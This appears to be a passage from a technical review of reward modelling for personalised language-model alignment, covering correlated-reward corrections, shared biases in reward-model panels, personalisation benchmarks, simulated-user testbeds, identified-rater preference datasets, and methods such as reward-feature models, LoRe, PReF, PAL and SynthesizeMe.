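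If ten real people all want accurate answers, the summed reward should count that preference ten times. It is much less clear that the sum should count the preferences in one dataset ten times because ten reward models trained on it give similar scores.

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) tested a correction for correlated rewards. The method, WAS-PO, first rescales each reward to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across a batch of answers. It then estimates the rewards' correlation matrix, Σ, and multiplies the rewards by Σ^(−1/2), which makes them uncorrelated while keeping them as close as possible to the originals. Finally, it adds the new rewards using the chosen weights.

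If two rewards have a correlation of 0.5 and the chosen weights are 1 and 0.5, an ordinary weighted sum is equivalent to summing decorrelated versions of the rewards with weights of 1.10 and 0.74. The second decorrelated reward then counts 68% as much as the first instead of 50%. WAS-PO applies the chosen weights to the decorrelated rewards, which is equivalent to weights of 0.97 and 0.26 on the original rewards.

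The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to write calls to software functions. Simple programs, not reward models, scored each call's accuracy, format, length and structure. The comparison method, GDPO, adds the rewards without correcting for correlation.

| Rewards | Training reward, WAS-PO | Training reward, GDPO | Accuracy on new prompts, WAS-PO | Accuracy on new prompts, GDPO |
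|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.970 | 0.985 | 0.457 | 0.474 |
| Three | 1.130 | 1.089 | 0.438 | 0.446 |
| Four | 1.306 | 1.257 | 0.486 | 0.516 |

With three or four rewards, WAS-PO's training reward was nearly 4% higher than GDPO's, and it was higher in all ten pairs of runs. WAS-PO was no more accurate on new prompts in any setting, although the differences with two and three rewards were not statistically significant and the four-reward figures come from only two runs. WAS-PO both corrects for correlation and rescales rewards differently from GDPO, and the team did not test these changes separately with three or four rewards. The higher training reward may therefore have little to do with the correction.

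The correction can also backfire. With two rewards whose weights are a and b, where a is larger, it gives the second reward a negative weight if their correlation exceeds

2ab / (a² + b²)

The policy then learns to lower that reward. This happened when the team trained the model on school math problems, with a weight of 1 for correct answers and 0.3 for correct answers in the requested format. The threshold was 0.55, and the two rewards correlated at about 0.98 early in training. The format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising.

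Olaleye and colleagues advise merging near-duplicate rewards, including reward models trained on similar data, or leaving them uncorrected. They did not test how strongly reward models correlate in training, but the correlation could matter for simulated users. If a user puts 70% of their weight on one model and 30% on another, the correction makes the second weight negative when the models' correlation exceeds 0.72. The correlation estimated above for public reward models is 0.76, so the correction would turn that user into one who dislikes what the second model rewards.

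### Why scores alone can't expose a shared bias

No correction of this kind can remove a bias that every reward model has, because the models' scores contain no sign that it is a bias. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this in a few lines. Suppose model j's score for an answer is the answer's true quality, q, plus an error, eⱼ:

scoreⱼ = q + eⱼ

Now add any amount h to the quality and subtract it from every model's error:

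scoreⱼ = (q + h) + (eⱼ − h)

Reward models can give the same scores whether they are all correct or all share a bias. For example, if ten models all give an extra point for a friendly opening line, friendly openings may really be worth a point, or they may be worth nothing and all ten models may be biased. Agreement rates, correlations and the effective number of users are the same in both cases, because researchers calculate them all from the scores.

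Disagreement between models reflects only the errors they don't share. Suppose ten models have a shared error with a variance of 0.9 and individual errors with a variance of 0.1. Their scores for an answer have an average variance of 0.09 around the panel's mean, but the error of that mean has a variance of 0.91. Swapping the two variances makes the models disagree nine times as much, with a variance of 0.81, but reduces the variance of the mean's error to 0.19.

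Changing how much each model counts in the average doesn't help either. As long as the weights sum to 1, the weighted average contains all of the shared error. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for using five judge models to pick the best of 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The panel picked a correct answer to between 9 and 13 problems, depending on the rule. The plain average got 12, and no rule was reliably better. The test was limited because the language model that wrote the answers was weak, so most problems had no correct answer to pick.

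Finding a shared bias requires information from outside the panel. A stronger model is a poor substitute for the truth because its own errors shift every panel member's apparent error equally, which looks just like a shared bias. Two outside references would solve this if their errors were independent. But when Afrin and Shihab compared two reference models from different families, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where personal taste matters more.

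Results from simulated users have to be checked against the choices of real people. Suppose every reward model in a panel penalises honest expressions of doubt, as all five did in the tests of shared biases. A method that learns to remove such expressions would then score well with every simulated user, whether or not real people preferred its answers.

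## Whether a high rank means a good match to individual people

A higher-ranked reward model should match most people's preferences a little better, because people care about quality as well as taste. But there is a limit to how much a higher rank can help. In the earlier example of quality plus personal taste, even a perfect measure of quality correlated with each person's preferences at only 0.77. Several recent studies suggest roughly where that limit is.

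### Pairs that differ in personal fit

*Personalized RewardBench* is the closest thing to a leaderboard for individual users. Its 2,830 questions cover arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture. They come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that includes each asker's earlier questions and a list of about five things the asker wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to cover the items on the list and another to avoid them. The benchmark counts the first answer as the right choice.

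Five annotators divided up the answers and rated them from 1 to 5. The first kind of answer averaged at least 4.8 for personal fit, and the second kind averaged less than 1.5. Both kinds averaged at least 4.3 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but the first kind scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on each. A reward model can therefore get some pairs right by detecting quality alone.

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy in any of the three areas, 75.94% on lifestyle questions. It is a general-purpose model used as a judge, and it may have had an advantage because it also wrote the answers. Among the trained reward models, InternLM2-7B did best, averaging 70.9% across the three areas. It scores only 87.6 on the original RewardBench, well below the top models, but it beat the RewardBench 2 leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which averaged 68.5%. The larger InternLM2-20B did worse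 than the 7B model in every area and averaged 65.9%.

Nearly all of these models beat the 50% expected from guessing, even though none had any information about the user. The team attributes this to overlap between personal wishes and common sense. For example, one person with a problem at work wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor, and a reward model can prefer an answer with that advice without knowing who asked. Writing style may also help. A simple classifier given only how often each answer used 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", could tell the two kinds of answer apart 61% to 65% of the time. That is not far below the reward models' scores, although the classifier had trained on the benchmark's answers and the reward models had not. Rewriting every answer in different words changed the reward models' accuracy by about 2 points at most, so they probably rely mainly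 on content.

Given the asker's list of wishes, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on 97.8% to 99.1% of pairs, so the pairs are easy for a judge who knows what the person wants. Reward models became less accurate when given the asker's earlier questions instead. They had been trained only on prompts and answers, not on inferring a person's wishes from earlier questions. When a separate model first turned those questions into a predicted list of wishes, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original scores.

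Each question has only one asker, so no two people disagree about the same pair of answers, and a model with no information about the asker could score 100%. If every question had a second asker who wanted the opposite answer, any such model would score exactly 50%. An accuracy of 70% therefore measures how well a model predicts what someone who asks that question is likely to want. A panel of simulated users needs different models to suit different people, and this accuracy doesn't show that they do.

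### Whether better scores lead to better answers

The same team tested whether the more accurate reward models also steer a policy towards answers that suit the asker. They steered the policy, a small language model with half a billion parameters, with best-of-16 in one test and PPO in the other. A judge model then scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how well they covered the asker's list. Without steering, the policy scored 0.136 on average.

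| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 66.8% | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate model came first in both tests, which raises the benchmark's score on the team's preferred measures because they give most weight to the top of the list. But the least accurate model came second in both. Across all six models, the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For accuracy on two older sets of personalised pairs, the correlations were only 0.03 to 0.14. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the experiment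 can't show that any of these benchmarks predicts much.

The PPO results are also erratic. Training omitted the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and with InternLM2-20B the policy's score fell below 0.01 in two of the three areas. Length may also explain part of the ranking. The judge gives higher scores to answers that cover more of the list, so a reward model that favours long, wide-ranging answers could rank high without matching any individual's preferences. The second-generation Skywork models' tendency to favour short answers would then lower their rank.

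### Shared norms and hidden biases

Individual preferences are a hard test for reward models trained on many people's pooled choices. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* tests an easier case, in which a dataset's makers consider one answer socially preferable. It compares 27 models in four domains: safety, everyday morality, ethical reasoning and social bias. Sixteen of the models are trained reward models, and the other 11 are language models whose preference training lets researchers calculate a reward from them.

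A typical morality item is about Jerry, who is late for work and can't find his toothbrush. In one version he buys a new one, and in the other he uses his partner's. The bias items compare a stereotypical sentence with one that contradicts the stereotype. The table shows how closely the results follow the original RewardBench score for the 24 models that have one and for the 13 trained reward models among them.

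| What the test measures | Rank correlation, 24 models | Rank correlation, 13 trained reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, morality and ethics | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |
| Avoiding stereotypes overall | 0.14 | 0.74 |

A high RewardBench score correlates with accuracy on safety, morality and ethics, where most pairs, like RewardBench's own, have an agreed answer. Among trained reward models alone, that correlation is weaker and not statistically significant. Neither correlation for gender is significant. The correlations for race and religion are significant, but across the 24 models they disappear when the researchers compare each model only with others from the same base-model family. Rank may therefore reflect the developers' choice of base model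 more than what reward training added.

Averages can also hide strong preferences. The first-generation Skywork 8B model chose the sentence that contradicted the stereotype in 49% of pairs, which looks neutral. By type of stereotype, the figure was 36% for gender, 42% for professions, 57% for race and 60% for religion. A researcher who checked only the average would treat this model as a stand-in for a user with no leaning.

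Averaging across models can also hide their individual preferences. When sentences differed only in the pronoun, the Skywork model scored the male version higher 73% of the time, while Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher 65% of the time. The average of their choices would be close to even.

Some of these preferences depend on wording. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which has the highest RewardBench score of the 24, was tested on carefully matched pairs of acceptable and unacceptable actions. When the prompt was a question about whether the following action was acceptable, and the answer described the action, the model ranked the acceptable action higher in only 39% of pairs. When the prompt was instead a request for a description of an acceptable action, accuracy on the same pairs was 99.6%. A simulated user built on this model could seem to have poor or excellent moral judgment, depending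 on how the researcher phrases the prompt.

### Whose opinions the scores resemble

A reward model that fits no individual closely might still resemble some groups of people more than others. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested this with seven public reward models, mostly from 2023, and 493 survey questions from OpinionQA. Each model scored every answer option, and Elle turned the scores into shares with a softmax, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options:

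share of option k = exp(reward of k) / sum of exp(reward) over all options

Elle then compared these shares with the real answers of 60 demographic groups, using the same Wasserstein score as PersonalLLM's test on these questions.

The choice of model affected the scores more than the choice of group did. On a second dataset, PRISM, which records the preferences of 1,500 people in 75 countries, the best model scored 0.93 against all respondents and the worst 0.73. But the models mostly fitted the same OpinionQA groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between their orderings of the groups. They fitted people from the American South and people with less formal education best. People with incomes below $30,000 and those who identified with neither main party also ranked high. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

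These rankings may partly reflect how the softmax works. It converts rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for four options into shares of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. If another model ranks the options identically but its rewards are a tenth as large, the shares are 29%, 26%, 24% and 21%, which looks like an evenly divided population. The second model fits divided groups well, whatever their members think, and groups with firm views badly. This could explain why groups with more extreme views ranked low for most models, even if the models share no opinions. Elle's results don't show whether the rankings come from this effect or from shared opinions.

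Elle also tried to steer the models towards particular groups with three kinds of prompt. One began with a short self-description, such as "I was born as a female", one gave an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and one included a survey question about the trait with the answer filled in. The effects were tiny, between 0.06 and 0.15 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and most models matched the target group better without the prompt.

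The likely reason is that reward models were not trained to use such information, as with the askers' earlier questions in *Personalized RewardBench*. This supports the suspicion that the 1,000 personas in PersonalLLM's comparison barely affected the reward model that received them. Elle ran most of the tests in 2024, and newer reward models built on stronger language models might respond better.

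### Replacing model judges with people

Many personalisation studies use other stand-ins for people besides reward models, such as synthetic conversations and language models that judge the results. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) instead used real conversations and human judgments at each of three steps that a personalised assistant might follow.

The first step is to extract lasting facts about a user from past conversations. Annotators rejected or doubted an additional 22% of the facts when the conversations were real rather than synthetic. Most of the errors came from reading too much into one request, such as concluding that someone was learning French because they had asked for a translation.

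The second step is to decide which facts matter for a new request. Three annotators each considered about 20% of the facts relevant, while five language models chose 40% to 60%. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), averaged 0.60 between two language models, 0.43 between two annotators and 0.30 between a language model and an annotator. Public reward models also agreed with one another more than with the crowd when they ranked Wikipedia items.

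In the third step, a model writes an answer using the relevant facts. The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than generic ones. On a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 strongly favours the personalised answer, they averaged 3.18, while the five model judges averaged between 3.41 and 4.02. Several model judges gave higher marks to answers that mentioned the user's interests outright, but such mentions made almost no difference to the annotators' ratings. The models that mentioned such facts most often in their own answers also tended to reward them most as judges.

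Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on the annotators' ratings, but the models' scores correlated with the average human rating at only about 0.3. There was little room to do better, because two annotators' ratings correlated with each other at only about 0.33. A fourth annotator who agreed with each of the three as well as they agreed with each other would correlate with their average at only about 0.44. The annotators were also judging on behalf of other people. The study shows that model judges differ from these three readers, but the users themselves might have rated the answers differently.

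### What a testbed has to get right

The comparison that Zollo and colleagues draw with ImageNet is a reasonable reply to all this: a testbed can rank methods correctly without copying people. Let H(m) be the score that method m would get with real users and S(m) its score with simulated ones. The difference is the simulation's error, e(m):

S(m) = H(m) + e(m)

For two methods, A and B, this gives:

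S(A) − S(B) = [H(A) − H(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)]

Simulated users can make large errors and still rank two methods correctly, as long as the errors for the two methods differ by less than the methods' true scores do. If simulated users overrate both methods by 20 points, the errors cancel and the better method still wins. But if real users favour A by 3 points, and simulated users overrate B by 5 points more than they overrate A, then B wins by 2.

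The model judges in Zhang and colleagues' study probably fail this condition for some comparisons. Judges that reward any mention of a user's interests would overrate a method that mentions them constantly, compared with one that adapts its answers without mentioning them.

A testbed is adequate for comparing methods if its simulated users rank them in the same order as real users do. Realistic behaviour doesn't guarantee this. *SimEval-IR* (2026), a toolkit for testing simulated users of search engines, compares how realistically they behave with how accurately they rank search systems. The most informative measure of realism had a correlation of only 0.43 with ranking accuracy. One simple simulator produced plausible clicks while ignoring whether results were relevant, but its rankings of systems had a Kendall's tau below 0.21 with the correct ones.

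Better simulators of search users can rank systems fairly well. *AutoSim* (2026) used simulated users to rank 14 real conversational search systems that assessors at NIST, the US standards agency, had already evaluated. The two rankings agreed on the order of about 75 of the 91 pairs of systems (Kendall's tau of 0.65). Among the six systems closest in quality, they agreed on only 10 of 15 pairs, although the figure was 14 of 15 for the following year's systems.

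A judge without a persona ranked the systems about as well as the simulated users did, so the rankings were accurate because the language model could recognise relevant results, which nearly all searchers want. This ability is much less helpful for testing personalisation, where the methods differ mainly in how they handle differences between people.

### Evidence from personalised assistants

*PRISM-X* comes closest to a direct test for AI assistants. Two years after the PRISM dataset was collected, 530 of its participants returned to talk with four versions of Llama, without knowing which was which. The first was the ordinary chat model. The second was trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, the third also learned a separate set of numbers for each participant, and the fourth was given a description of the participant in its prompt. GPT-4o then simulated each participant in the same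 experiment.

People liked the individually trained version best, followed by the pooled, ordinary and prompted versions. GPT-4o produced the same order when it held its own conversations, but when it read the participants' conversations instead, it put the pooled version ahead of the individually trained one. The comparison between those two matters most to a personalisation researcher, but the participants' ratings of them differed by only 1.5 points out of 100. The result is therefore weak evidence against simulation in general and a good reason not to use it to compare versions that people rate almost equally.

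GPT-4o was far less accurate about individuals. It agreed with a participant on about 61% of pairs of versions when it read that person's conversations, and on about 56% when it held its own conversations with the versions. Participants' rankings agreed with their own ratings on about 79% of pairs. GPT-4o also had a strong bias towards whichever version came first. When it held the conversations, it ranked the first version best 45% of the time and the last version best only 7% of the time. Because the researchers shuffled the order each time, this bias mostly cancelled out across the experiment, which helps explain how poor individual judgments could produce a good overall ranking.

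In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025), a system asks a user to compare a few pairs of answers and then picks the best answer from a fixed pool. The team compared methods on language models playing described people, then tested three of the methods with 960 human participants and found that the improvements held. But the participants followed assigned instructions about what to prefer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvements would hold for their own, less tidy tastes.

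Both studies simulated users by prompting a language model. No published study seems to have made the same comparison with public reward models as the users, so the defence of PersonalLLM as a testbed is plausible but untested. A researcher could test it by running the same methods on PersonalLLM's simulated users and on returning participants like those in *PRISM-X*. Four methods would be too few, since a random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of being correct, compared with 1 in 720 for six methods. Several of the methods would also have to be good and personalise in different ways, because even poor simulated users can rank a working method above a broken one.

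## Reward functions learned from the choices of identified people

A developer who wants a reward function for one particular person can fit it to that person's own choices, which is more direct than searching for a public reward model that resembles them. Each choice then needs a label showing which rater made it, and most preference datasets leave this label out. The label can be a random number, so nobody needs to know the rater's name.

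The main obstacle to learning a reward function from one person's choices is that an ordinary reward model is trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, and very few people will make that many. Practical methods therefore learn most of the reward function from a large group and only a small part from the individual.

### Datasets that record who chose

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants first completed a survey about their background and values. Most then held six conversations, two on any topic, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1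 to 100. An ID links each score to the participant's survey.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), is larger than PRISM. Its 3,603 hired annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India picked the best of four answers 233,319 times. Two-thirds of these choices were between non-English answers. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. In PRISM, by contrast, participants wrote their own prompts, so two of them rarely judged the same answers, and it is often unclear whether they differ in taste or just asked about different things.

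| Dataset | Raters | Typical rater's contribution | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 rated sets of answers | Other languages, several raters per prompt |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 choices among four answers | Numerical ratings of each answer |
| Chatbot Arena (33,000 conversations) | 13,383 | Two or three conversations | Enough choices from most raters |
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | 40 | About 3,750 pairs | Many raters, other tasks |
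| Anthropic's HH | 115 | Unknown | Labels showing who chose |

The figures for the Reddit summaries come from *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which left out annotators with fewer than 50 choices. *PEARL* (2026) describes Chatbot Arena's votes as anonymous, but Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, used a release that links votes from the same user.

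*PEARL* also names PRISM as the only public dataset with persistent user IDs, information about each user, numerical ratings and several answers per prompt. But PRISM's participants were mostly white, Western and educated. The researchers also told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so PRISM provides little evidence about who likes long answers, which is one of the most obvious differences between users.

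Such data is scarce partly because collecting it takes up participants' time. PRISM participants spent 70 minutes on average and earned about £10 each. *EpiPersona* (2026) calls collecting preference data with individual identities "exceedingly difficult".

### Answers too similar to reveal a taste

Someone's choice between answers shows a preference only if the answers differ in the relevant way. A grieving person may want a reply that draws on their faith, but their choice can't show this if all four answers are secular.

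To find out how often this happens, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, separately from the 3,603 annotators. For everyday prompts, each person chose among answers that the team had selected to represent different values. One dimension ran from traditional to secular values, and another from security to self-expression. People in all five countries varied widely on both. The English answers of 21 language models were almost all on the secular and self-expressive side, and matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

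Four answers drawn independently from one model included a traditional one on only 15% of prompts, on average. Asking a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%. Community Alignment uses this method for three of the four opening answers.

Policies trained to favour one of these values barely changed when training used PRISM's original answers, but beat their starting versions in about 70% to 90% of comparisons when it used the more varied answers. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that varied answers help, but not how well the policies would suit real people.

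Like other tests that select for disagreement, Community Alignment may make personalisation look more valuable than it would be in everyday use.

### Shared features and personal weights

Barreto and colleagues call their method a reward-feature model. A neural network converts a prompt x and an answer y into d numbers, the features φ₁(x, y) to φ_d(x, y), which are the same for everyone. Person h has d weights, and their reward is the inner product of the two lists:

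r_h(x, y) = w_h1·φ₁(x, y) + w_h2·φ₂(x, y) + … + w_hd·φ_d(x, y)

Each simulated user in PersonalLLM has the same form, but the features are ten public reward models. Here, the features are learned from the choices of people who disagree with each other, and the weights can be negative.

Suppose there are two features, detail and warmth, and two people, Eva and Raj.

| | Detail | Warmth | Eva's reward (weights 1, 0.5) | Raj's reward (weights −0.5, 1) |
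|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Answer B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, Eva's lead of 1.0 for A means she picks it 73% of the time, and Raj's lead of 1.75 for B means he picks it 85% of the time.

Training has two stages. The first trains the shared network and every rater's weights together on choices from a large group of raters, using the usual loss but calculating it from each rater's own reward. When Eva picks A and Raj picks B, an ordinary reward model can't fit both choices, but this model can reduce the loss for both by learning a feature on which A and B differ and giving Eva and Raj different weights on it. Neither has to explain their choice, and the researchers don't have to decide in advance which tastes matter.

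The second stage adapts the model to a new person. The network stays fixed, and only the d weights change to fit the person's choices. Because the features are already known, this is ordinary logistic regression, which predicts a choice from the differences between two answers' features. Its loss is convex, so the fitting can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. In the team's main tests, the network had 2 billion parameters and each new person added 32 weights.

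A model with too few features cannot represent some tastes. Adding too many can effectively give each rater a separate reward model, so little of what is learned from existing raters applies to new people.

The features are also hard to interpret. Doubling a feature and halving everyone's weight on it leaves all the rewards unchanged. More generally, any reversible mixing of the features can be cancelled by the opposite mixing of the weights, as Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. A learned feature may therefore blend warmth and detail instead of measuring just one of them.

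### Why extra choices can't replace extra raters

Barreto and colleagues also ask how far a model's loss on its training data can be from its expected loss across all users. Suppose m raters each make n choices, and each loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a given model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

(1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18·g·m·(A/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

A measures how much the loss varies between one person's choices, averaged over people, and B measures how much the average loss varies from person to person. Collecting more choices from each rater shrinks A/n towards zero but does not change B, while adding raters shrinks the whole bound roughly in proportion to 1/√m.

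For example, take A = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05:

| Raters | Choices each | Total choices | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.150 |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.148 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |

Asking the same 20 people unlimited questions barely helps, because their answers reveal little about anyone else. With the same values of A and B, the bound is 0.084 for the 40 Reddit annotators and 0.005 for the 3,603 Community Alignment annotators.

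The bound is smallest with one choice per rater, but a single choice is too little to fit anyone's weights. The bound limits only how misleading the training loss can be, so the loss itself can still be high. To apply the bound to new users, Barreto and colleagues treat fitting the weights as part of the model, which takes several additional choices from each rater.

The bound above also assumes that the model was fixed in advance. A second version covers a model selected by training and grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models that training could have selected.

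### Tests on 500 new users

The 13 text properties in the team's main tests give 2¹³ = 8,192 possible artificial users, one for each combination of likes and dislikes. In the standard setting, each user likes each property with a probability of 70%, and 60 of these users supplied the choices for the first stage, on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The model saw only their choices and never the 13 properties. The team then adapted it to 500 new users:

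| Choices by the new user | Accuracy on the user's other choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

An ordinary reward model scored 62.6% without using any of the new user's choices, so personalisation made predictions worse for users who had made five choices or fewer. The personalised model was ahead by about 8 points after ten choices and 14 after 30, although the margin of error at 30 is about 8 points either way. Accuracy also rose as the number of raters in the first stage increased from 20 to 100, as the bound suggests.

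Most of the benefit came from distinguishing between raters in the first stage. When the team trained an ordinary reward model and refitted only its final layer to ten choices by each new user, accuracy was 62.9%, about the same as without refitting. More complicated networks did worse than the ordinary model, probably because they had too many parameters to fit. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, general-purpose language models of the time, scored close to chance with the ten choices in their prompts. The team suspects that they applied a default standard for good answers instead of using the choices.

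In a best-of-n test with up to 40 answers per prompt, the adapted model also selected answers that suited the new users better than those the ordinary model selected, and its advantage grew with n.

These artificial users suit the method unusually well because their rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, as the method assumes, and they never contradict themselves. Real people may contradict themselves, and their preferences may not be weighted sums of such features.

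### LoRe and PReF

Two other teams published nearly the same reward function at about the same time. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also combines shared reward functions with personal weights, but its weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. It therefore models each user as a mixture, as PersonalLLM does, and a modeled user can't prefer an answer that every shared function scores lower. This limit matters less than in PersonalLLM, because the shared functions are learned from people with known disagreements. If some raters like curt replies, training can fit their choices better by learning a function that rewards such replies.

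With LoRe, a developer can also use a public reward model to supply features for describing people, rather than to stand in for them. The developer removes the final layer, which produces the model's score, and learns several new scores from the remaining network. Similar refitting failed in Barreto and colleagues' test, but that test had to fit 1,024 weights to ten choices. LoRe first uses the whole group's choices to find a few combinations of features that matter, so each new person needs only a few weights. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* builds on LoRe by separating shared preferences from individual ones, and reports better predictions.

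Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, allows negative weights. The features and weights multiply each other, so training both from a random start often gives poor results. PReF instead starts from a singular value decomposition of the record of who chose what, which is a standard way to find the main patterns in a table. It also penalises large weights.

The second problem is choosing which questions to ask a new user. PReF keeps track of which weights are still plausible and picks the pair of answers for which those weights give the most different predictions. If PReF has learned from a user's first nine choices how much they value detail but little about how much they value warmth, the tenth question compares a warm answer with a cool one. The paper reports that 10 to 20 questions are enough.

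In a small test with real people, PReF's personalised answers beat GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. Part of the improvement could come from preferences that most participants shared. A comparison with answers personalised for someone else would show how much of the improvement depends on the individual.

### What other methods store about a user

*PAL*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes each user by an ideal point. In one version, a network places similar answers close together in a space, and a user's reward for an answer falls with its squared distance from their ideal point. This suits a preference for moderation, such as wanting about 150 words and disliking both 20 and 600. Each ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes that all users share, so a new user needs only a set of weights. A user with no history can start with the average user's weights, which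 might avoid the poor early predictions in Barreto and colleagues' test.

On the Reddit summaries, PAL predicted new users' choices with 91.6% accuracy after ten examples, while the rival methods scored about 55%. But this version of the dataset has only two kinds of user, those who prefer longer summaries and those who prefer shorter ones, and PAL also had two prototypes. The test shows that PAL can quickly recognise a preference about length, but it doesn't show whether PAL can capture the tastes of the real annotators.

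*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes variational preference learning, which uses a second network, called an encoder, to summarise some of a user's choices as a list of numbers. The reward model receives this summary along with each answer. Adding random noise to the summaries during training helps the reward model handle users it hasn't seen. The encoder can summarise a new user's choices without any fitting. In a comparison on four artificial raters, this method and the reward-feature model were both about 61.5% accurate.

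SynthesizeMe, by Ryan and colleagues, stores a written description of the user instead of numbers. A language model looks at pairs of answers that the user has judged, guesses which answer the user preferred in each pair, and explains why. The system discards explanations that led to a wrong guess and keeps the set that best predicts choices it has held back. The language model then turns these explanations into a persona, which a judge model receives in its prompt along with a few informative past choices.

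| Method | Stored for each user | What happens with a new user |
|---|---|---|
| Reward features, PReF | Weights, which can be negative | Logistic regression on their choices |
| LoRe | Non-negative weights that sum to 1 | The same kind of fit, within those limits |
| PAL | Weights on shared prototypes | A fit of the weights alone |
| Variational preference learning | A numerical summary from an encoder | The encoder reads their choices |
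| SynthesizeMe | A written persona and some past choices | A language model writes the persona |

A written persona works with different judge models, and its user can read and correct it, but much of a typical persona may fit other people about as well. PRISM participants had described what they wanted from an assistant, so Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona matched its own participant's description. With the best personas, it found a match 56% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for a randomly chosen participant.

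Methods that read choices without fitting anything can also be systematically wrong. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a simple one-layer transformer remains wrong about some new users however many choices it is given. It averages the choices and converts the average into weights with one fixed linear rule, but the true relationship is curved. The proof doesn't cover larger networks. It also doesn't show that choices contain too little information, since logistic regression can recover the weights from enough varied choices if the features are right. The team proposes recording how long each choice takes, because a quick choice tends to indicate a strong preference.

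### Results with real users

Ryan and colleagues compared several of these methods on 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM participants. They included only people with at least five usable pairs, which excluded about 99% of the Arena users. They also kept only prompts that left room for personal taste and pairs on which five language model judges disagreed. The table shows the accuracy of methods built on Llama 3.1 8B for the users in the test set.

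| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model alone | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| Judge model with SynthesizeMe | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| Ordinary reward model, trained on both datasets' users | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| The same reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.7% | 62.7% |

The margins of error are 4 to 6 points for Chatbot Arena and 1 to 2 for PRISM. SynthesizeMe clearly helped the judge model, but an ordinary reward model that is the same for every user beat every personalised method that wasn't built on it. Adding SynthesizeMe to that reward model made no clear difference.

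The comparison isn't quite fair, because the ordinary reward model learned from the full datasets and the personalised ones from the filtered data. Even so, it shows how much a developer can gain from data on the right population before distinguishing between its members. It is also consistent with the small difference in *PRISM-X* between the individually trained assistant and the one trained on pooled ratings.

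A longer history of choices helped. On Chatbot Arena, each additional choice raised the accuracy of the largest SynthesizeMe judge by about 0.8 points, in a test of up to 15 choices. Past choices were also more useful than demographic details. For PRISM participants, the largest judge model scored 57.8% with a selection of their past choices and 53.9% with facts such as their age and country.

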